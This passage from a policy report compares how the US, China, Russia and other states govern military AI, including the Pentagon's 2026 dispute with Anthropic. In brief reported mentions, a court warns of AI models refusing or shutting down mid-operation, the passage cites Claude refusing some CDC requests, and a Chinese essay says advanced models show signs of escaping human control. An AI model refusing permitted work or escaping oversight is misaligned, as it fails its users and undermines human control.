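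Surveys of AI researchers often deal with a different question. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. An expert could give that answer whether they thought countries should race to get there or all slow down.

Officials' views matter more for policy, but the evidence about them is mostly anecdotal. Reporters for the news site Axios wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's most senior officials had come back to China. Officials choose what to tell reporters, and these officials were about to leave office and had a record to defend.

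### Whether race language changes policy

Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Lu that people in Washington can get anything done if they "attach the word China" to it. There is some support for this in the Pentagon's request for AI money, which Lu reports rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while officials and contractors were warning about China. But AI also improved a great deal in those years, and the Pentagon might have asked for more money anyway. It would help to compare two similar programmes, only one of which its backers had presented as part of a race.

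People have also used race language to support opposite policies, so an official's belief in a race is not enough to predict which policy they will choose. Officials under Biden restricted chip sales to stop China from reaching AGI first. Under Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, because winning meant that the world used American technology. Companies were similarly divided. Anthropic favoured tighter controls, and the chipmaker Nvidia opposed them.

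In Ireland, Trump gave the race as his reason for not slowing down, but he also dismissed warnings about AI as concerning "things that won't happen". Someone who thinks that would probably refuse to slow down even without a rival, so his answer is not a clear case of race language blocking a slowdown.

The language may have more effect abroad. Lu recounts a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards. This is a single remark, but it describes the process Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, in which one country's talk of a race weakens people in another who would rather not race.

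Race language does not always win domestic support, either. The Pentagon used it in its 2027 budget request, but Congress has still not provided most of the money for AI and drones.

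## United States strategy in its own documents

American officials have written rules and strategies for military AI since 2012. One of the main documents deals only with weapons. The others mostly concern intelligence, planning, office work and the industry that supplies the technology.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, explains the new version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to reduce the chance that a weapon fails and attacks an unintended target. It does not single out any rival country.

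The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and nobody has to approve each target. The main safeguard is a review by three senior officials before a weapon enters formal development and another before it enters service. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or request an operator's input. They also check that lawyers have reviewed it and that there are plans for realistic tests, or results from them. A substantial change to the algorithm or the intended targets requires a new review.

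Many systems are exempt from the senior reviews. A munition that patrols for missile launchers would need both reviews, but a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode would probably need neither, because the directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases against incoming missiles. It also exempts "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Software on such a weapon may find possible targets and draw the operator's attention to them. A drone that suggests targets for an operator to approve can therefore enter service without a senior review, even though it could present a milk lorry as a launcher and the operator could accept it. The drone would still need testing and a legal review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews.

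The directive does not cover the officer at headquarters with 40 suggested targets unless the software is part of a weapon system. It also excludes cyber operations, unarmed drones and mines. In 2023 the department added an exclusion for "systems that are not weapon systems", which is not among the exclusions GlobalSpec lists for the earlier version. The addition was probably only a clarification, but it makes clear that the directive does not cover target lists from software outside a weapon system.

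The revision changed little else of substance. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise weapons programmes, but set no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change and therefore considered the policy inadequate.

### The Third Offset, Project Maven and the AI principles

An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an opponent's larger forces. The United States relied on nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s and on precision weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for a third offset and named Russia and China as countries whose new weapons were eroding the American lead. Robert Work, the deputy secretary who ran the effort, put AI and autonomy at its centre, largely to help people decide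 faster. The Third Offset guided research and budgets but added no rule about which decisions people must make.

In April 2017 Work signed the memorandum that created Project Maven, partly to keep an advantage over more capable competitors. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so the project's first job was to build software that could pick out objects in footage from the campaign against Islamic State. The software might label a vehicle, and an analyst would decide what the vehicle was doing there. Maven began as intelligence analysis, but an army can use the same labels to draw up a target list, and Maven's successor has since been used in combat. Google worked on the project but chose not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested in 2018.

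The department adopted five principles for AI in February 2020, for use in combat and outside it. People must exercise appropriate judgement and remain responsible for what AI does. The department must try to limit unintended bias, make sure its staff understand the systems they use, test each system for a defined purpose, and be able to switch it off. These principles apply to the officer's target list, so someone should have tested the program on lorries, for instance. But they don't set a pass mark or specify who must reject a program that fails. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon can get senior approval only if there are plans to follow the principles. A target-ranking program doesn't need that approval.

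### White House documents of 2024 and 2025

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 came closest to a general policy on military AI. It told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly and safely to keep the United States ahead of competitors, whom the public text did not name. A companion framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove people from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also required them to assess, test and supervise other "high-impact" uses. Unlike the directive, the framework covered uses of AI based on the harm they might do, whether or not the AI was part of a weapon.

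The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, names China as a rival and deals mainly with regulation, data centres and exports. Its few measures for the armed forces include training staff, setting up a proving ground for autonomous systems, automating routine work, and securing priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. The plan adds nothing on which decisions about the use of force must be made by humans.

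### The AI strategy of January 2026

U.S. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) on 9 January. It was one of three memoranda the department issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and calls the competition both a race and an "AI arms race", but he refers only to "adversaries" without naming a country.

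Hegseth ordered seven projects. Swarm Forge, which pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting, is the most likely to involve autonomous weapons. Agent Network is for decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Ender's Foundry is for simulation. Open Arsenal would turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons within hours. Project Grant concerns deterrence, but its description is too vague to show how. Of the last two, one would bring the GenAI.mil chatbots to all three million personnel and the other would automate the department's office work. Most of this is outside Directive 3000.09, which Hegseth does not mention.

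Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI does not quite do what its users intend. The defence secretary is recommending the trade of safety for speed that Armstrong and colleagues modelled. He wants suppliers to be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to test how a model behaves in a task such as ranking targets.

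The strategy lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. The senior reviews of autonomous weapons are required by department policy rather than law. The directive lets only the deputy secretary waive them, and only when the need is urgent. It is unclear whether the board could also waive them.

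The table compares the documents.

| Document | Stated aim | Rival named | What people must decide | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, 2023) | Prevent unintended attacks | None | "Appropriate" judgement over force | Weapons |
| Third Offset (2014) | Restore the technological lead | Russia and China | No new rule | All military technology |
| Project Maven (2017) | Analyse drone video faster | Islamic State | No new rule | Intelligence |
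| AI principles (2020) | Use AI ethically | None | People remain responsible | All military AI |
| National security memorandum (2024) | Lead in AI and use it safely | None | Nuclear use; oversight of high-impact uses | All national security AI |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Win the AI race | China | No new rule | The whole economy |
| AI strategy (2026) | Build an "AI-first" force | None | No new rule | All military AI |

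The United States therefore already treats military AI as a separate subject, but its rules are much more detailed for weapons than for anything else. The two documents that mention China, or Russia and China, are poor evidence of how the armed forces are responding to those countries. One is a plan for the whole economy, and the other was a broad programme that began before most current AI existed.

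### Controls on advanced chips

The United States has also tried to slow China's progress by restricting the chips it can buy. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. Officials said China was using such technology to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and for autonomous systems, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Most of the military uses they listed were not autonomous weapons.

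A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of the rule's thresholds. One was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chip but had slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has fast memory, making it good at running trained models.

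The United States has since both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of AI chips to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, just before companies had to comply. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case, with limits on volume. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times as much as the H20.

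People disagree about whether the chip controls work. Supporters cite Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Opponents reply that DeepSeek soon produced a model close to the best American ones, using about 2,000 H800 chips. But those chips were legal when Nvidia designed them, so the example is better evidence of the gap in the 2022 rule than of how well the stricter rule that followed works. Smuggling makes the effect harder to judge. Researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range too wide to show whether smuggling undermined the rules slightly or badly.

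Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has called U.S. chip export controls a failure, saying they encouraged China to develop its own chips. He has an obvious interest in selling there, and China was trying to become self-sufficient before 2022, but the controls did give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers. To judge whether the controls failed, researchers would need to know how fast China would have advanced without them.

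Chip export controls probably matter less for ordinary military software than for the largest models. The Chinese military contracts that McFaul and colleagues counted averaged about $256,000, enough to buy roughly ten top chips. Export controls can make it hard for a laboratory to acquire 100,000 chips, but they can hardly prevent an army from obtaining ten, or from using a Chinese model trained by someone else. The controls are therefore mainly part of the competition over AI as a general technology and the race to superintelligence.

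### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI led to a public dispute with Anthropic in 2026. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes July 2025 contracts under which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would each build prototypes for up to $200 million, with work ranging from "warfighting" to logistics.

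The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. In January Hegseth's strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract within 180 days.

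Anthropic's two limits did not affect most military AI. Its policy for the department already permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. A program that ranked targets for an officer to approve would not, on its face, have crossed either limit. But Anthropic wanted a stricter rule on autonomous weapons than the department's Directive 3000.09, which allows such weapons once they have passed review. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides still disagreed, because a commander who launches a munition to hunt for missile launchers is involved even though the munition picks the target.

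On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

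Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, justified the decision in a four-page memorandum, arguing that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He later added that Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is what Anthropic meant, the objection is serious, because a unit under fire can't wait for a company to approve an exception. But the day after the memorandum was complete and Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close here" on a contract.

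The courts have since reached opposite results under the two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the department could test each model first. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute replied in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

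On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause operations to fail. This is a better argument than Michael's. A model may refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening, and the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Testing would catch some such refusals but probably not all. But other companies' models can refuse too, and Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque model.

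Rival companies accepted the department's wording. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI quotes a contract that allows "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law and established safety protocols. *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that OpenAI still prohibits three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". OpenAI would enforce these limits by running its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and not on devices such as drones. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in a note to staff. Running a model only in the cloud makes it harder to build into a weapon, but would not prevent its use for ranking targets at headquarters. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should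 not be labelled a risk.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. DW reported that the department described the permitted use as "lawful operational use". By September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's Claude, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

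Lin's ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the appeals court's decision keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

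### Practice behind the documents

Outsiders cannot tell how often the Pentagon uses senior review, its oldest safeguard. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, seven years after the directive created it. Asked again in January 2023, a defence official would not discuss individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed a review, or the reviews were secret, or programme managers had decided that their weapons were exempt. The directive requires the department to record such exemptions but not to publish them.

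The new contracts are no easier to examine. The Intercept, the news site that published Biddle's article, had to sue for the 2025 agreements and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. In July 2026 Senator Warren's office complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about the contracts' safeguards or how it was using the tools. Suppliers may know little more about how the tools are used. Anthropic told the court that it could not see what the department typed into Claude, so it would have had no direct way to know if an officer had asked for a list of targets.

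## The strategies of China, Russia and other states

China has no known public equivalent of Directive 3000.09. According to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, the PLA works under an undisclosed "military strategic guideline". Outsiders therefore piece together China's approach from a national technology plan, articles in the army's newspaper, a textbook and diplomats' statements. These sources were written for different readers and sometimes contradict one another.

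### The 2017 plan and military-civil fusion

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Under the plan, China would keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The council also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

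Some American analysts saw a military challenge from China before the plan appeared. The Strategy Bridge article *数字化*, published the month before, begins by stating that China aspires to surpass the United States in AI for military as well as economic reasons. The plan partly supports this view, since it calls AI a new focus of international competition. But it has only one short section on military use, and most of it covers factories, farms, courts, hospitals and elder care. It is therefore mainly evidence about the competition over AI as a general technology.

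Military-civil fusion is China's policy of moving technology, people and facilities in both directions between civilian and military organisations. The State Council wanted universities, companies and arms makers to talk regularly and share standards and research facilities. It also wanted AI to support command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction", which probably means war games. Local governments then wrote their own plans. One of these, the *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*, translated by CSET, describes fusion as the point where economic innovation meets the building of a strong military.

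The word "fusion" may make the policy sound more unusual than it is. DigiChina's translators called it "military-civilian integration", a term the Pentagon might use for its own contracts with AI companies. The verbs in the 2017 plan are mostly "encourage", "promote" and "guide", and the Chinese contracts described earlier were ordinary purchases, most of them small. China and the United States differ more in what happens when a company refuses to cooperate. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won in one court. A 2017 Chinese law requires every organisation to support the state's intelligence work, and it is hard to imagine a company successfully suing the PLA.

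Chinese companies can also help the army without a formal agreement. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), a commentary on the state of AI, describes three leading Chinese models from the summer of 2026, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. Anyone can download all three and run them on their own servers without paying for a licence, including PLA units and those of other militaries, such as India's or Ukraine's. One independent evaluation ranked Kimi K3 fourth out of 189 models, so China has roughly met its 2025 goal for software, a little late.

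China has not caught up in chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending American export controls, so he had an interest in saying this. But he also said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, which suggests that China will accept slower chips for now to develop its own.

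### What "intelligentised" warfare means

Chinese military writers divide modern warfare into three stages. Armies fought mechanised wars with tanks and aircraft, then informatised wars by linking those weapons through networks. In an intelligentised war, they use AI at every step, from watching the enemy to directing fire.

In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, published in the Chinese military's newspaper, the PLA Daily, Zhang and Meng (2026) describe a way of fighting in which people make the qualitative judgements and machines do the calculation. For example, software might search intercepted communications for an enemy commander's habits, while officers decide what is worth fighting for. Because the best plan changes while officers look for it, they instead choose one that has good odds and is easy to adapt. Soldiers, drones and command posts each assess the battle and share the results, so the force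 can keep fighting if the enemy destroys its headquarters.

*管窥智能化作战管理内在机理* (Zhang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), published in the same newspaper two weeks later, goes further. It describes a system in which a commander gives only a general intention. Software turns this into smaller tasks with fixed limits, such as boundaries that units may not cross and periods of silence. It then publishes the targets as a list of jobs, and no headquarters decides which unit attacks which target. Each unit calculates the resources a job would take and its own chance of survival, then compares its results with those of other units, and the most suitable one "claims" the target. If the enemy destroys that unit on the way, another takes over.

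The army would load the same rules of engagement and target descriptions into every machine before the battle, so that those that lost contact would still reach similar conclusions from whatever they could detect. Units could change their routes and tactics within set limits, and the wider system would replan only if a local problem threatened the whole operation.

Suppose a commander orders the artillery in a valley silenced. The software lists eleven launchers, but one is a milk lorry, and the nearest drone selects it as a target. Zhang and colleagues describe no stage at which a person checks the list. The drones' shared training, which they present as a strength, could make the error worse, because every other drone would probably misidentify the lorry too.

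The article is a theory of how to fight, though, not a regulation or a description of equipment. The PLA's published request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft suggests that someone wants to put part of that theory into practice. American plans are fairly similar, since Hegseth's Agent Network is also meant to run from planning to attack.

### Doubts within the army

Western accounts of intelligentised warfare rely heavily on articles like these. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), by the American research organisation CNA, drew on 52 articles that media affiliated with the Communist Party published between October 2017 and December 2020. Such a survey can show what Chinese writers were discussing but reveals very little about what the army owned. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute published an English translation of the main textbook, the 2020 edition of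 *Science of Military Strategy*, as part of *In Their Own Words*. The institute used translation software and warns readers to expect errors.

Early Chinese articles on military AI were often extravagant. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, by the Washington think tank CSBA, cites one author who thought that Star Wars would "become a reality". Many writers saw AI as a rare chance to leap past stronger armies. But when the paper came out in 2021, the PLA had not adopted a definition of "intelligentisation", let alone a formal plan for it.

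More recent articles are often cautious. In October, PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* (2026), whose title means roughly "Military rules before algorithms", warned that better technology does not automatically make an army better at fighting. Muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only together with changes in organisation, tactics and command. In early December, PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) argued that human wisdom cannot be replaced in decisions about war and that people bear the final responsibility. Zhang and colleagues' system for claiming targets appeared within a week of that article. Either the editors saw no contradiction between the two, or the army has not settled how much it wants machines to decide.

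The PLA also lacks recent experience of major war, a problem largely unrelated to American AI. It last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. For about a decade the Chinese military press has complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Zhang and Meng propose a database of past wars and exercises that commanders could consult through a large model to draw on experience they lack. This might help, but officers who have never been in a battle are also poorly equipped to notice the model's mistakes about battles.

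### China's position on arms control

China gave the CCW a position paper on military AI in 2021. Li Song, the ambassador who presented it, said China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) told the UN much the same. It added that humans must always bear final responsibility, and that states should test AI systems according to how risky they are.

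A Chinese government white paper on arms control followed in November 2025. In the English text published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government says it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and is modernising according to global military trends and its own defence needs. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026) similarly cites Friedrich Engels as writing that new technology changes how armies fight almost by force, often against the will of their commanders. On this account, China is responding to general changes in warfare rather than to the United States.

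This claim is hard to test because China's defence needs plainly include dealing with the US Navy, which many of the PLA requests described earlier were meant to track. Not all Chinese writers want merely to follow a trend, either. Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare* summarises a PLA Daily article that urges planners to shape future wars instead of reacting to them.

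Mokry of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, sees the white paper as an attempt to shape new security rules while being open about only some things (*The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, 2025). The Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang also sees a more active policy, but attributes it partly to worry that new technologies are blurring the boundaries between kinds of warfare (*Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*). Both may be right, since a government that fears a technology has good reason to want a say in the rules for it.

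China's wording on human control is stricter than America's. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said in June 2026 that all relevant weapons should remain under human control "at all times", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). That seems to rule out drones that claim their own targets, but China's 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks described unacceptable autonomous weapons in terms that fit few weapons an army would want: lethal, free of human involvement throughout, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. China treated a weapon that people can halt at any time as being under control, so the drones might be acceptable if the commander could call them off. The ability to call them off is a weak safeguard in Zhang and colleagues' system, which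 is designed to keep working when the drones lose contact.

China wants the UN to lead in making the rules, every state to take part and decisions to be made by consensus. It also wants to protect trade in technology. In October 2026 the First Committee adopted a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology, the fourth since 2021, which urges states to avoid restrictions inconsistent with their international obligations (Yicai's *中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026)). At the same committee, the head of the Chinese delegation blamed the stalemate in arms control on America's obsession with "absolute strategic advantages" (Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026)).

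But China has also turned down a modest set of rules. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither the United States nor China joined the declaration at the third REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026. Yang (2026) reports in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, would prefer the two countries to lead the rule-making rather than wait for Europe.

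They may have begun to do so in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, when Trump met President Xi Jinping. The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes. He then gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The first version would stop drones from choosing targets by themselves, but the second would allow it as long as a general had ordered the operation. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) says China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

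### The Qiushi essay

Three days before that meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on the global governance of AI under the name Qing Yuan. In one paragraph of *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) lists dangers that cross borders. Armies are deploying unmanned weapons faster, command software leaves less time for decisions, and an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan adds that international law is poorly suited to autonomous weapons and leaves gaps in responsibility for war crimes. Qing Yuan is more alarmed that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival.

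Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom jacquesthibs cites, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers think the passage may reflect only the journal's own view. The translation is also debatable, because the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, can mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, but this matters less because the words about human survival are plain. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version published on the journal's website eleven days later, kept the whole passage.

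Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of these risks when Anthropic researchers warned about them that summer, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the warning. The essay calls for technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, but not for slower development. It suggests that governments build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate forecasting and disaster relief, and hold "long-term dialogue" on autonomous weapons. It argues for this gradual approach because export controls and exclusive clubs, plainly meaning American ones, have damaged the trust needed to cooperate on military AI. The approach may be too slow if the threat to survival is as serious as the essay warns.

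In the stag hunt described earlier, a state can safely hold back only if it thinks its rival also fears disaster. The essay gives American officials some reason to think China does, but it is weaker evidence of how China will act, because Chinese companies show little sign of holding back. The developer Zhipu, for instance, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", as jacquesthibs reports.

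### Russia and Ukraine

Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019. Liu, a Chinese colonel, writes that Russian plans also aimed to make 30 per cent of the army's weapons unmanned by 2025. Cheap drones may have taken Russia well past that target by number of weapons, but it probably fell far short by cost.

The war in Ukraine has shaped Russian practice more than any strategy has. Before 2022 the army showed off expensive robotic vehicles such as the Uran-9, a small unmanned tank. It has since concentrated on drones and loitering munitions that factories can make in large numbers, often with foreign electronics. In 2025 it formed a separate branch for unmanned systems.

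Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. In the 2025 talks, according to Bruun and colleagues, it was among the few states, with China, Israel and the United States, that insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description of these weapons. It then joined the United States in opposing a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia has an obvious reason to resist limits on drones that can finish an attack on their own, because Ukraine jams its drones.

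Ukraine has far fewer people than Russia, and its distinctive choice has been to use machines wherever it would otherwise need soldiers. A drone whose software takes over for the last few hundred metres can still hit its target after jamming cuts the pilot's signal, so each pilot accomplishes more. In most such systems, the pilot chooses the target before the software takes over. The government's Brave1 programme connects hundreds of small companies with the units that will use their products, so the companies can quickly find out whether those products work.

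### Other states and NATO

Israel has a small standing army and has used software to produce targets faster than its analysts could. It also exports loitering munitions, and in the 1990s it sold China the Harpy, which homes in on radar. In Geneva, most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but Israel had reservations, partly because the phrase might require control at every stage from design to use.

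India shared those reservations, as Bruun and colleagues report. In June 2026 an Indian ambassador told a UN meeting that human judgement must be preserved "throughout the AI lifecycle", according to NDTV. This does not conflict much with India's reservations, because a speech creates no obligations, while a treaty text might. India is particularly concerned that developing countries should have fair access to the technology, so it dislikes rules that could preserve the lead of states that already have it.

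The United Kingdom has concentrated on connecting its armed services' sensors and weapons. In 2025 it promised to build a "digital targeting web" by 2027, so that one service could attack a target found by another. France's priority has been to rely less on American suppliers, and in 2024 it set up its own defence AI agency, which also runs a classified supercomputer. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has probably made that priority look more sensible.

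South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000 in 2025, because a lower birth rate left fewer conscripts. The country wants machines to do more of the guarding along its border with North Korea. It has also helped lead the REAIM summits.

NATO owns few forces, so its main task is to make its members' systems work together. It adopted common principles for AI in 2021, and in 2025 it bought a version of the American Maven Smart System for its headquarters. The system gives allies a shared picture of the battlefield but also makes them all depend on one American supplier.

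### One race or several problems

The table compares six states.

| | Main aim | Human control | Private firms | Exports | Preferred rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Keep its lead | "Appropriate" judgement; weapons may choose targets | Must allow "any lawful use" | Limits sales of advanced chips to China | National policy and voluntary principles |
| China | Modernise and avoid dependence on foreign technology | "At all times", though being able to halt a weapon may be enough | Fusion with the army; little room to refuse | Arms only to states; AI models free to all | UN rules by consensus |
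| Russia | Win its present war | Left to existing law | Work to the state's wartime needs | Few, since the war uses most output | Existing law |
| Ukraine | Make up for a shortage of soldiers | Pilot usually picks the target | Many small firms work directly with units | Restricted in wartime, now easing | Voluntary principles |
| Israel | Find targets faster | A person formally approves | Start-ups beside large arms makers | Sells loitering munitions widely | Existing law and narrow definitions |
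| South Korea | Make up for a shortage of conscripts | People remain responsible | Large industrial groups | A growing arms exporter | Summits and voluntary principles |

Much of the table lists what governments say, and its columns are not equally reliable. A country's exports leave some evidence abroad, whereas its policy on human control may be only a diplomatic statement. China's white paper allows arms sales only to sovereign states and requires buyers not to pass the arms on, but these principles do not cover a language model that anyone can download. Governments' stated preferences about rules can also change with the forum. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but the next day he told reporters that he and Xi would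 agree on "joint guardrails".

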